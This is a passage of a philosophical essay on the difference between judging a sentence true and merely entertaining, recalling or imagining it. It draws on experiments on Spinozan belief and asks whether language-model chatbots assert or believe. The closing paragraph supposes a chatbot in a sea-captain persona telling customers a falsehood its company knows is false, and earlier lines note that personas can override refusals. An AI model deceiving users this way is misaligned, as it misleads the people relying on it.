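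Neither side of the debate gives Ana a way to tell whether she is judging. People can recite real words without meaning them, and if Gauker is right, Ana only imagines speaking, even at the junction. The debate still matters to Wilkinson, who relies on real inner assertions to explain how people know their own minds.

### Knowing a judgement by making it

All the proposals so far treat Ana's thought as something she comes across and has to identify. Wilkinson thinks this is their mistake. In his view, inner speech is something people do, and people usually know what they are doing without observing it.

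He borrows an example from Kevin Falvey of a man who is sitting on the sofa with a newspaper when a friend asks him to go for a walk. The man says he can't, because he is making bread. The dough is rising in the next room. The friend could have known this only by watching him earlier, but the man knows it without having watched himself, because he is the one carrying out the plan.

In another example adapted from Falvey, a man means to make Irish Breakfast tea but absent-mindedly spoons Darjeeling into the pot. A neighbour watching through a telescope concludes that he wants Darjeeling. When the man notices the tin, he does not draw that conclusion about himself. He either corrects the mistake or decides to have Darjeeling after all. If he changes his mind, he knows this without observing the change, because the decision is his. Wilkinson credits Richard Moran with the point that an observer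 is always one step behind.

If judging is like this, Ana knows that she has judged the bridge closed because she settled the question herself, when she wanted to know which way to go at the junction. She doesn't find a sentence in her mind and then ask what kind of thought it is. When she invents her excuse, she likewise knows that she is imagining, because that is what she set out to do. This fits well with Matthew Boyle's claim that a judgement completes the project of making up one's mind. Similarly, someone counting the chairs in a room knows she has finished when she reaches her answer, and doesn't need to examine how the last number felt.

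A defender of this reply can accept the four-step argument. Whether Ana is judging may depend on a commitment that she could not find in her experience, but if she knew about the commitment through making it, she would not need to find it there. Confabulation is not much of a problem for the reply either, since the man can know that he is making bread and be wrong about what gave him the idea.

This kind of knowledge is fallible. Wilkinson imagines a cook who thinks the soup needs pepper but says it needs salt. If she doesn't notice the slip, she will wrongly assume that she said "pepper", though she is right about what she judges the soup to need. Wilkinson takes her mistake to show that she was not relying on what she heard herself say.

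Inner speech may not always be something people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gregory argues that most of it is not, because people usually cannot give a reason for saying a particular sentence to themselves, do not control it and are not trying to produce it. Munroe adds that people can use inner speech to plan what to say aloud and to correct themselves as they talk, but have no further inner voice with which to plan or correct inner speech itself. If Ana's sentence simply came to her, she does not know about it in the way the man knows about his bread.

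Tom Frankfort replies that much inner speech is part of deliberating, which is something people do. This reply fits Ana's case at the map, where she is trying to settle a question, better than her case at the junction, where she may simply believe the sign. A more general answer is that the sentence need not be the judgement. Ana may have no control over which words come to her and still know that she has settled whether the bridge is closed. This answer also works if Gauker is right that inner speech is imagined. Johannes Roessler thinks that people can imagine an assertion in order to answer a question, and that knowing what one is thinking is a special case of knowing what one is doing. On this view, Ana would know whether she was imagining the words to find out about the bridge or to practise her excuse.

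A harder problem comes from Wilkinson's concession that people can find out whether they have been insincere only by interpreting themselves. When Ana tells herself on a long drive that she isn't tired, she may know that she is asserting this inwardly without knowing whether she believes it. So knowing that one is making an inner assertion is not enough to know that one is judging. A defender of the reply could say that people know a judgement, rather than an inner assertion, by making it, and that Ana has not settled whether she is tired. But people can also be unsure whether they have settled something, and then they may have to look at how they go on to behave.

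So Ana can know whether she judged a sentence true even though she cannot tell by inspecting her experience. Even on Carruthers's theory, she usually knows what she has judged, because she is good at interpreting herself. If Wilkinson is right, she often does not even need to interpret herself, and she can answer her brother that evening because she remembers what she was doing when the words went through her mind.

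If he asked a year later, she might remember only the words and the confident tone, and not whether she had been at the junction or inventing an excuse. Considering the bridge would tell her only what she thinks about it now. To find out whether she was judging then, she would need other evidence, such as an old message telling her brother that she would be late.

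## Do people believe what they understand before they assess it?

When Ana puzzles over her map, she seems to have the thought that the bridge is closed without accepting it. Spinoza denied that this is possible, according to the psychologists who revived his view. They read him as holding that a person accepts an idea in understanding it and can reject it only afterwards. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, suggest that the experience of understanding something without believing it may be an illusion.

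This view is usually hard to tell apart from Descartes's two-step account, because on both, people end up accepting what they find true and rejecting what they find false. But suppose something distracts Ana just after she has understood a sentence. If understanding comes first and assent second, she should have no opinion on whether the sentence is true. If understanding includes acceptance, she should go on believing it, even if she would otherwise have rejected it a moment later.

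### Primitive credulity

Long before anyone tested this, philosophers had noticed how much people accept without thinking. The Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson called one such state "being under an impression that". In his example, which Price retells in the Gifford Lectures, a man sees someone ahead of him in the street with his friend Tom's build, reddish hair, dark blue overcoat and rolling walk. He hurries up, greets him as a friend, and finds that he is a stranger. On Cook Wilson's account, the coat and the hair brought Tom to mind, and the man neither weighed them as evidence nor considered that this might be somebody else. People are in the same state when they take the clear liquid in a bath to be water, or believe someone who tells them that it is still raining.

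Price holds that assent involves preference and confidence. The man had neither, so he did not assent to the thought "That is Tom", yet he did more than entertain it. His friend's coat explains why he thought of Tom, but not why he took the stranger to be Tom.

Price finds an explanation in what the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain called "primitive credulity". The Victorian essayist Walter Bagehot put the idea most forcefully: a child at first believes everything, and adults do the same in their dreams. In Price's version, people naturally tend to accept any proposition that comes to mind unless something checks this tendency. They learn to check it because false beliefs lead to painful surprises, but never completely, and they slip back when tired, ill, frightened or angry. Price suggests that the man in the street has slipped back in this way. On this view, people's ability to suspend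 judgement is what needs explaining.

Price thinks Cook Wilson draws too sharp a line between such impressions and reasonable belief. Someone who estimates that a hill is a mile and a half away may be relying on years of experience, none of which he can recall. Ana may likewise be relying on experience when she accepts the detour sign without question, since she has followed many such signs and found the road closed.

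Primitive credulity is a weaker doctrine than the one psychologists took from Spinoza. If Bagehot is right, a wary adult can avoid accepting an idea in the first place. On the Spinozan view, she accepts it anyway, and wariness only helps her reject it afterwards.

### Interrupting people before they can disbelieve

Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library. One system for marking the books puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so a new book has no tag until someone has read it. Another system tags only the fiction, which is less work, but a new novel then looks like a history book until someone has read it. Descartes's view resembles the first system and Spinoza's the second. One could find out which system a library uses by slipping in a new novel, stopping the librarian from reading it, and asking what kind of book it is.

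In their main experiment, 35 students believed they were learning words of the Hopi language. A computer showed sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each, and after a pause it usually showed the word "true" or "false". The researchers had invented the words, so the students could judge a sentence only by this verdict. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the verdict appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they saw the sentences again as questions and answered "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

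| Sentence and answer | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentence, answered "true" | 55% | 58% |
| True sentence, answered "false" | 22% | 17% |
| False sentence, answered "false" | 55% | 35% |
| False sentence, answered "true" | 21% | 33% |

The interruption did not harm the students' memory of true sentences, but it made them much worse at identifying false ones. Spinoza's view predicts this asymmetry. However, correct answers to false sentences fell by twenty percentage points, while answers of "true" rose by only twelve. The rest of the drop came from students saying that they had no information or had never seen the sentence, which is closer to what Descartes would expect. The evidence is also thin, because each student had only two interrupted sentences of each kind and the rise in "true" answers narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

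A second experiment tested whether being on guard protects people. Twenty women watched videos of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy or had been put in a sad mood before being asked to smile. When a tone task distracted them, the women correctly identified only 35% of the false smiles, compared with 65% when they weren't distracted, but they did no worse with the genuine ones. Learning that a smile was false before seeing it, rather than after, made no detectable difference. This seems to count against Bagehot, because a woman who already knew that the next smile was false could have resisted it. But each woman saw only one false smile with both a warning and a distraction, and the researchers discarded two women's data, which left eighteen answers, too few to show that warnings don't help.

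In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Malone and Romin Tafarodi studied decisions as well as memory. Participants acted as judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false details made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Half the participants had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers while they read the false details. According to Yudkowsky's blog post *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (2007), participants without this task recommended about six years in prison when the false details made the crime seem less serious and about seven when they made it seem worse. For distracted participants, the figures were 5.83 years and nearly twice that. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a student they had read false information about.

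A false detail could affect the prison term a reader chooses without her believing it, since a frightening scene may stay in her mind even when she knows it never happened. But distracted readers also misremembered more of the false details as true, so some of them probably believed those details when they chose a prison term. It is still unclear whether they already believed them while reading.

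### Believing the statement or losing the label

The students might have given the same answers without believing any of the false sentences when they read them. Suppose a student reads "A twyrin is a doctor" and sees the word "false", but hears the tone before she has memorised the verdict. Later she recognises the sentence but cannot remember the verdict, so she guesses that it was true. Because that guess is wrong only when the sentence was false, interruption would impair only her answers about false sentences, as it did in the experiment.

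Gilbert and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection and gave two replies. First, the test included some sentences the students had never seen. When students mistook one of these for a sentence they had seen, they called it false more often than true (8% against 3%), so they did not guess "true" when they had nothing to go on. Second, people who are unsure tend to hesitate, but the students took no longer to answer about interrupted sentences than about uninterrupted ones.

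Neither reply rules out a guess based on familiarity. A student has no basis for judging a new sentence, but an interrupted sentence is familiar, and people may treat familiarity as a sign of truth. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) suggest this explanation for some of their own results in *The Power of the Truth Bias*. Their participants also tended to call new statements false when they mistook them for old ones. Familiarity could also explain the speed of the answers, because a sentence that comes easily to mind can prompt a quick, confident mistake.

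Guessing is an even more serious problem for the experiment with the faces. According to Street and Kingstone (2016), the participants had to choose between "true" and "false". A participant who could not remember what she had learned about a man therefore had to guess, and it is reasonable to guess that a smiling man is happy.

The library comparison makes this difference easy to miss. A librarian who finds an untagged book may assume it is non-fiction when someone asks about it, but that doesn't mean anyone had an opinion about the book when it went on the shelf. Likewise, a person may answer "true" today because a sentence has no label in her memory, even though she neither believed nor disbelieved it yesterday.

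### Falsehoods that tell people something

Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor is almost useless, because the word could still mean anything else. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that this was why the students had trouble. By contrast, someone who learns that "George owns a television" is false can picture George as an unusual and perhaps bookish man. She doesn't have to remember the sentence together with a label marking it false.

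Twenty students saw photographs of people, each with a statement and a verdict on whether it was true, and a tone sometimes interrupted them. For statements that are uninformative when false, such as "This person drinks tea for breakfast", interruption made the students more likely to remember false statements as true, but not true ones as false, as earlier research had found. For statements that are informative when false, interruption did not make the students more likely to remember false ones as true. If people believed every statement on understanding it and needed further effort to reject it, interruption should have left the students believing both kinds of false statement.

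A defender of Spinoza could answer that people reject informative falsehoods so quickly that the tone came too late. The statement and its verdict were on the screen together for four seconds, which is long enough to believe a statement and then reject it. Hasson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that did not rely on later memory. Sixteen students read statements such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then had to decide as fast as possible whether a string of letters was a word. People recognise a word faster when they already have a related idea in mind, so someone who believes this statement should be quick to recognise "optimist". The students took an average of 626 milliseconds to recognise such words after statements marked as true and 721 milliseconds after statements marked as false.

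The most direct evidence against Spinoza's view in these experiments comes from the cases in which the students did not yet know whether the statement was true. If they had believed it automatically, they should have responded as fast as they did after a statement marked as true, but they were slower, taking 698 milliseconds. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers did not measure how long the students took to recognise "optimist" after an unrelated statement, so an unmarked statement may have helped a little. A defender of Spinoza's view could then say that the students believed the unmarked statements, but more weakly than the ones marked as true.

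People also usually know something about the subject of a claim they hear. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out that most of the evidence for Gilbert's model comes from experiments with made-up facts, and argue that background knowledge lets people reject a false statement quickly and without effort. If Ana's brother says that the bridge is made of cheese, she hardly has to stop and think to disbelieve him. Participants in the experiments with invented words had no such knowledge to use.

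### Mandelbaum's defence of Spinoza

In *Thinking is Believing* (2014), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends the strong view that the way our minds work makes it impossible to entertain a proposition without believing it. He compares believing to getting angry at a rock after stubbing a toe on it, which people do even though they know the rock is not to blame. Similarly, on his view, listeners who are told that every sentence on a list is false will still believe each one as they hear it read aloud. He holds that believing is passive and effortless while rejecting takes effort, so distraction should interfere only with rejecting.

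His case is helped by his treating belief as a matter of degree. He claims that entertaining a proposition raises a person's confidence in it at least to a level that would generally affect behaviour, given suitable desires. He leaves the exact level to future research. The listeners may therefore believe a sentence only weakly and briefly.

Gilbert and colleagues offer a reason to expect people to believe what they understand before they assess it. A driver who sees a dog lying in the road swerves without first considering whether the dog is real. Since language developed much later than perception, people may process what they hear in much the same way as what they see. But in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A person who has measured the lines still sees them as unequal but no longer believes that they are. So something can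 be presented to a person as true without the person believing it.

They also point to how people test hypotheses. Someone asked to find out whether a stranger is outgoing tends to ask questions that would be useful mainly if she is, as though he already believed it. On their interpretation, he has come to believe the hypothesis by entertaining it. But he may just find it easier to look for what he has been told to look for. If Ana phones the radio station and asks when the bridge closed, she may already believe that it closed, or she may just be asking clumsily whether it did.

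Ana at her map is harder for Mandelbaum to explain. For several minutes she alternates between thinking that the bridge is closed and thinking that it is open. According to Mandelbaum, she believes each in turn, strongly enough that it would usually affect what she does. Yet she doesn't plan a route through the tunnel or set off for the bridge. He could say that each belief weakens the other, or that she rejects each before she can act on it. Both answers are possible, but they make it hard to say what would count as evidence that she had been neutral.

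Sentences containing "if" also raise a difficulty for Mandelbaum's claim that a person believes a sentence whenever it becomes active in her language of thought. When Ana's brother thinks "If the bridge is closed, Ana is late", the sentence "The bridge is closed" is part of his thought. If this is enough to make it active, he momentarily believes that the bridge is closed, even while he watches traffic cross it. If it is not enough, something about the larger thought prevents him from believing the smaller one, which raises the question of why his intention to suspend judgement could not prevent belief too.

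Mandelbaum says he wants only to show that his model is plausible and deserves further study. It probably does, since it explains why distraction so often makes people more credulous. But primitive credulity explains this too, because distraction would make it harder for people to hold back a tendency to accept what they hear. Of the experiments described here, only the one in which each woman knew in advance that some of the men's smiles were false favours his stronger view, and it was too small to settle the matter.

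### Recalling what one never believed

These experiments also show how a sentence that someone merely remembers can later become something she believes. Gilbert, Krull and Malone taught thirty other students some facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, for example that it has white fur. They then asked the students to judge a series of statements, some of which contradicted those facts. The students normally recognised 83.1% of the false statements as false. They recognised only 75.5% of those they had read as quickly as possible about ten seconds earlier, without having to judge them, even though they had learned the contrary facts three times over.

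The researchers see this as evidence that reading a statement includes accepting it, but the same result would occur if the earlier reading had only made "Glarks have brown fur" familiar. By contrast, students who had judged the statement earlier did better the second time. This also fits the familiarity explanation, since those students could remember their verdict. The students still rejected the false statement three times out of four, so under either explanation, reading a sentence made them only somewhat more likely to judge it true.

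Pantazi and colleagues found a similar weakness in people who were not distracted. They adapted the crime-report experiment for 74 French-speaking students, who listened to a man and a woman taking turns to read. The students knew that one voice gave only false information, taken from unrelated cases. Half also had to count the forms of the verb *avoir* ("to have"). The false details influenced how severely the students judged the criminals, both in the group that counted (an effect of 0.48 standard deviations) and in the group that did not (0.57). Both groups also mistook false statements for true ones more often than the reverse, and students who made this mistake more often tended to be more influenced by the false details.

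A second version, with written reports and 43 students, was closer to the original experiment. The false details again swayed both groups, and distraction made no clear difference. But the students responded correctly on only 18% of the trials in the distracting task and may have been ignoring it much of the time, so this is a weaker test of distraction than it appears.

These results do not fit well with Gilbert and his colleagues' explanation. They proposed that readers kept false beliefs because a distraction stopped them from taking the second step, but the students in Brussels were not distracted. Perhaps rejecting a statement is so difficult that people often fail at it even under good conditions. A simpler explanation is that many of the students rejected the false details when they heard them, and later remembered the details better than they remembered who had said them.

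People also confuse what they have read with what they have seen. Pantazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Klaus Fiedler and others showed participants the inside of a flat and then gave them true and false statements about it. In a later test, participants remembered seeing things that only the false statements had mentioned, and distraction made no difference. Someone who reads that there was a piano by the window will probably imagine one, and the image may later be hard to tell from a memory of the room. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio also found that people pick up false information from fictional stories, including ones that are easy to read.

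The same could happen to Ana. When she invents her excuse for missing dinner, she imagines the drive, the detour sign and the closed road, and she knows that she is making it up. She rehearses the story several times. Two years later her brother mentions that evening, and she pictures the sign so easily, with its yellow arrow and the rain on it, that she thinks she remembers it. She now judges that the bridge was closed, and would say so sincerely.

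Her rehearsal helped to cause a judgement she made two years later, but that doesn't make the rehearsal itself a judgement. A road sign can also cause a judgement without being one. We also can't learn from these experiments what makes something a judgement, because the researchers have to distinguish judging from the alternatives in order to interpret their results. They observe only that a participant presses a button marked "true" or recommends a longer prison sentence. To conclude that the participant believes what she read, they have to assume that she is not guessing, playing along, or reacting to a scene she knows to be fictional.

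The same is true of Spinoza's view. Suppose that Ana accepts every thought as soon as she understands it. Then she has to do something to become neutral at the map, and judging doesn't always come after a period of neutral thought. A defender of the assent view could reply that assent is automatic and that people have to withdraw it. But when Ana goes from accepting the thought to merely considering it, she gives up something she still had at the junction, and that could be a feeling, an act of assent, a readiness to turn the car or a commitment.

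## When does a text-producing system assert or believe something?

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to sequences of text, which lets it predict and generate continuations (Chalmers 2023, *Can Large Language Models Think?*). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which their makers train on huge amounts of text and then train further to give helpful answers.

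Suppose that such a model outputs "The bridge is closed" on four occasions. The first time, it is answering a traveller who asked whether she can drive across. The second time, it is listing the sentence as one of two possibilities in its working before an answer. The third time, it is responding to a request to repeat, word for word, the first line of a pasted radio bulletin. The fourth time, it is writing a short story on request, and a ferry operator in the story says the sentence.

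These cases mirror Ana's judging, wondering, recalling and imagining. The sentence is the same each time, so we cannot tell the cases apart from the sentence alone. The surrounding text helps, but mainly by showing what the user asked for. A language model also may never judge anything to be true, whereas Ana certainly does.

Judgement, belief and assertion could also occur separately in a model. The lying ferry operator asserted something he didn't believe, and a model might likewise count as asserting something because of its place in a conversation, even if it believes nothing. Or it might have a lasting belief about the bridge that none of its outputs ever express.

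### What the five accounts would require

If judging is a feeling, the answer to the traveller is a judgement only if something in the system has experiences. We can't tell from the output whether anything does. A model can produce "I am quite sure the bridge is closed" because it has learned from the writing of people who were quite sure of things, and it can give the ferry operator in the story the same words. It is also unclear what would have the feeling. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that the philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the only plausible conscious subjects here are the hardware and the individual "forward pass". A forward pass is one run of the model's calculation, which adds a single word or part of a word to the text. If it were the subject, whatever felt convinced when the model produced "bridge" would no longer exist when it produced "closed".

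The assent view requires a further step that happens when the model answers the traveller but not when it lists a possibility. Adding "It is true that" to the output would not supply this step. The model would need an internal state that marks a content as true, is distinct from merely representing that content, and helps produce the answer.

On Hanks's view, the model must attribute to the bridge the property of being closed. One objection is that a system that has only processed text cannot think about bridges. Williams and Bayne reply in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that understanding comes in degrees. Blind people partly grasp the concept of red through its connections with other concepts, and many leading chatbots now process images and sound as well as text. If the model does predicate, Hanks has to explain what cancels the predication in the other three cases. This is easier than it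 was for Ana at her map, because the text contains the request for a story or a recitation. But the model may be judging only in Reiland's thin sense, which need not involve making up one's mind.

The later-role account is the easiest for a chatbot to satisfy. After telling the traveller that the bridge is closed, it will typically recommend the tunnel and advise her to allow more time. After writing the story, it will do neither, except within the story. But these effects may end with the conversation, and a minute later the same model's reply to someone else may be that the bridge is open. In this respect the closure resembles the defence lawyer's premise. The resemblance doesn't settle whether the chatbot judged the bridge closed, because the lawyer had her own view throughout, and Ana's judgement just before the crash was also brief.

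On the commitment view, the model asserts what it outputs only if it is answerable for it. If the traveller asks "How do you know?", the model will readily produce a defence. The debate about machine assertion is mainly about whether it is obliged to give her one.

### Whether a model can assert

Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, chatbots have the function of informing people, since people keep using them only because their answers are accurate often enough. Second, their outputs seem to come in different modes, such as answering, asking, quoting and storytelling. People complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it writes a false sentence in a story. Third, chatbots behave much like asserters. They defend and explain their outputs, mostly avoid contradicting them, and retract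 them when someone shows that they are unsupported.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) assumes the second point. It treats "The meeting is at 3 PM", from a model with no access to a calendar, as an assertion that claims knowledge the model doesn't have. But something can mislead people without asserting anything, as a stopped clock does. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared a speaker who asserts a sentence with one who reads it aloud, and found that models can distinguish assertion from other acts. This ability doesn't show that models make assertions themselves, just as a theatre critic can tell good acting from bad without being an actor.

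Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current models cannot assert. On their account, an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models trained only to predict text fail the first requirement. Those further trained to be correct may meet it but fail the second.

Williams and Bayne hold that an asserter can be sanctioned only if others keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots meet the first condition and that some may meet the second, because people's ratings shape them during training. To show why the third is necessary, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but nobody would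 say that it asserts that the room is at twenty degrees. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for anything to be bad for it, and they see little reason to think that chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

One might object that a dying witness can still assert who shot him, although his reputation for honesty no longer matters to him. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is at least the kind of being that people can sanction. Assertion would then depend on what kind of thing the speaker is, not on anything it does in the conversation, and we couldn't tell whether the traveller received an assertion without first settling whether anything can be bad for a chatbot.

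*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Brandom's theory, on which speakers keep score of one another's commitments. People do score a model's outputs, but on this view the model keeps no score of anyone's. Engineers could not give the model the standing of a speaker by adding a capacity, because people confer that standing. A defender of machine assertion can reply that people could then confer it on chatbots. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we can't make sense of our dealings with chatbots unless we attribute speech acts to them. We must therefore either broaden our notion of responsibility or deny that chatbots really speak, and denying it would leave us with no words for what they do. Still, a chatbot does not become responsible for what it says just because people treat it as responsible.

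Schlangen (2025) points out that if only persons can assert, one can infer either that models do not assert because they are not persons, or that they are persons because they assert. He thinks chatbots produce only "loose talk".

Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate category, which they call "proto-assertion". For example, a toddler says "Zoo!" when asked what she did today. She only partly understands what others know and expect, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense, but what she does is clearly related to what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with a different mixture of the relevant features. A thermometer doesn't qualify on their view because it can't explain its readings or switch to telling a story.

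Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that promising, betting and asserting don't come in degrees. The example of the toddler is a good reply, because it is hard to believe that she makes her first full assertion one day having done nothing like it the day before. But she is also learning to answer for what she says, and adults treat her as someone who will. The category describes the chatbot's abilities well, but it doesn't settle whether the traveller has anyone to blame if the bridge turns out to be open.

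Perhaps she can blame whoever runs the chatbot. In an example from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and makes the request through her. Similarly, if the city's transport department uses a chatbot on its website and takes responsibility for the answers, the department might assert through it that the bridge is closed. Williams and Bayne accept that this is plausible for some systems, but they doubt that anyone takes responsibility for a general-purpose chatbot's answers, since no person has approved or even seen the particular answer.

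Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests instead that talking with a chatbot is a kind of make-believe in which people treat it as a character who can speak. People can still learn from it, just as someone who says that a town is in the heel of Italy makes believe that Italy is a boot but gives good directions. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots as merely better props than calculators. Mallory could accept that chatbots and calculators work very differently inside but deny that any of these differences means that chatbots speak.

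### Whether a model can believe

The model might believe that the bridge is closed even if the traveller has received no assertion. According to interpretationism, a model can have such a belief fairly easily. On Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version (2025), quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. Goldstein and Lederman think chatbots want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also have whatever goals the prompt gives them. If we add the belief that the bridge is closed, we can predict that the chatbot will suggest the tunnel and correct a traveller who plans to cross at noon. Nobody could make that prediction by reading through the billions of numbers that make up the model.

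A critic may say that a system built to continue text would write what a believer would write whether or not it believed anything. The interpretationist replies that to believe something is just to be predictable as a believer across a wide enough range of behaviour. Asking for more means going back to a feeling or an inner act. The critic would do better to question whether the system is that predictable. If the chatbot changes its answer and says that the bridge is open when the traveller rephrases her question, it fails the interpretationist's own test. Smolin and Wilder report that the most capable models do well on tests of this kind. Representationalists, who think that beliefs are internal states with the right content and causal role, would also require such a state inside the model.

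Interpretationism is a theory of belief and does not specify which outputs are judgements. If the model believes that the bridge is closed, it presumably still believes this while producing the story.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls chatbots "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". As Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) point out in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, a quasi-belief can explain some of what a belief would explain, without our having to decide whether it is one. The concept is useful for predicting what a chatbot will do, but it is meant to leave open whether the chatbot believes anything.

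In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend attributing full, not "quasi", beliefs, desires and understanding to chatbots. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question draws on knowledge, and knowledge involves belief, so they think that accepting the first observation leads to the rest. They also deny that people who talk this way are speaking loosely. Someone who says it is three o'clock will, if pressed, correct that to two minutes past, but someone who says ChatGPT answered her question sees nothing to correct.

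The argument is weakest at its first step. Callers can say that a recorded timetable line answers questions without having to retract it, but nobody infers that the recording believes the trains are running. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the recording cannot handle a follow-up question. That is a good reply, but it means that the chatbot's wide range of behaviour supports the conclusion and the word "answer" adds little.

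### Role-play and the assistant

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave an influential reason for caution in *Role play with large language models* (2023). Beckmann and Butlin draw on this paper and an earlier essay, *Simulators*, to describe a model as able to play a vast range of characters and as producing text by playing one that suits the context. The helpful assistant is one of these characters. On this view, the answer to the traveller has more in common with the story than it seemed to, because the model supplies an assistant's line in one case and a ferry operator's in the other. We can say that the assistant thinks the bridge is closed, but only in the sense that Hamlet thinks his uncle is a murderer.

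The comparison with an actor is imperfect because an actor also has opinions offstage, where he may be sure that the bridge is open. If everything a model produces is a performance, it has no offstage opinion to contrast with its lines. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) credits Chalmers with sharpening the distinction between playing a role and realising it. A man who acted the patient father every day for thirty years without lapsing would be hard to distinguish from a patient father. A defender of the role-play view can answer that chatbots do lapse, since users can sometimes talk them into a quite different character within an hour.

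Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah keep the idea of characters in their "persona selection model" (2026), but do not treat them all alike. A persona is the character whose voice a model writes in. Models learn from text that people wrote, so a good way to predict how a passage continues is to work out what sort of person would be writing it. According to Marks and colleagues, models learn to do this during their first stage of training, picking a persona that fits the context and continuing as that persona would. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot leaves the other personas in place but makes the assistant persona by far the most likely.

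If this is right, the traveller gets the assistant by default, while the ferry operator appears only because someone asked for a story. The persona selection model does not show that the assistant believes anything, since even a dependable assistant could still be a character. But it does give interpretationists something fairly stable to attribute beliefs to.

### Which entity would have the belief

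Suppose one traveller credibly tells a chatbot that a bridge has just reopened, while another, in a separate conversation, tells it that the bridge is still closed. If the believer is the trained model, it now seems to believe both claims. Chalmers rejects the trained model as the believer partly because it behaves so differently in different conversations. He adds that it is an abstract object, like a mathematical function, and does not change during a conversation.

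A particular computer is no better a candidate for the believer. Beckmann and Butlin explain that successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and that one machine often handles many conversations at once. This suggests that the believer is a "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the hardware is. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* cites Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real and stays the same cart although machines around the world support it. On this view, the two travellers are dealing with two believers, neither of which contradicts itself.

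Sometimes a company switches a conversation from one model to another halfway through. Chalmers therefore prefers the "thread", a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch brings in a new mind. At each step, a model draws on both the words so far and stored results of its earlier processing, which can include something like a plan. When Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the second line began. A new model can't use the old one's stored results, so it has to process the transcript from the beginning and might be working toward "habit" instead. In the bridge case, the new model would inherit the sentence "The bridge is closed" but not whatever stored results led the old model to write it.

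They use the same point against Birch, who holds that a lasting conversational partner is an illusion because only the transcript and the similarity of the model's workings connect one step with the next. The stored results supply a much richer connection than he allows, but whether that makes the system a believer depends on whether the states carried forward are beliefs.

Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas. On the "instance-persona" view, a mind lasts only as long as one persona is active in one conversation. Chalmers reports hearing from people who believe that a conscious being, which he calls "Aura", has emerged in their chatbot over many exchanges. If a conversation drifts from the assistant to Aura, this view implies that one mind has replaced another. An opponent can cite Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went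 through his head. People said he was "no longer Gage", but he was still the same man, with the same memories. Aura likewise has access to everything the assistant processed earlier in the conversation.

On the "model-persona" view, all the assistant's conversations on a given model belong to one mind. This fits the reaction of a user who loses her account, gets the same model to produce Aura again and feels that she has recovered an old friend. But the problem of the two travellers returns, since a single assistant would have been told opposite things. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person believing different things at different times, except that here the mind has branched. The view also requires personas to have fairly sharp boundaries, and Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for this incomplete.

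### Whether a line in character is the system's own

When the assistant writes a story in which a ferry operator says the bridge is closed, most of these views imply that the line expresses nobody's belief. Like a novelist, the virtual instance is writing a story, and it is still acting as an assistant that has agreed to do so. The persona views agree if the ferry operator is only a shallow role. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such roles from personas, which reorganise a system's apparent beliefs and values more thoroughly. An assistant playing the Harry Potter villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not.

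The views disagree about what happens when a character takes over from the assistant. Suppose the assistant denies that the bridge is closed, but the conversation later drifts to Aura, who tells the traveller that it is closed. On the instance-persona view, Aura's statement may express her belief but cannot express the assistant's, so nobody has changed their mind. On the virtual-instance view, one believer has changed its mind as well as its character. If even the assistant is only a part that the model plays, neither statement is the system's own.

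A line spoken in character can also deceive someone. Suppose a ferry company gives its chatbot the persona of an old sea captain and instructs it to tell every customer that the bridge is closed, which the company knows is false. A traveller asks about the bridge, the captain says it is closed, and she buys a ticket. She takes the answer as fact, not fiction, and the persona does not cancel the claim. The company has plausibly asserted a falsehood through its chatbot. The chatbot may have no belief about the bridge, or, if the assistant playing the captain has seen the traffic reports, it may believe that the bridge is open.

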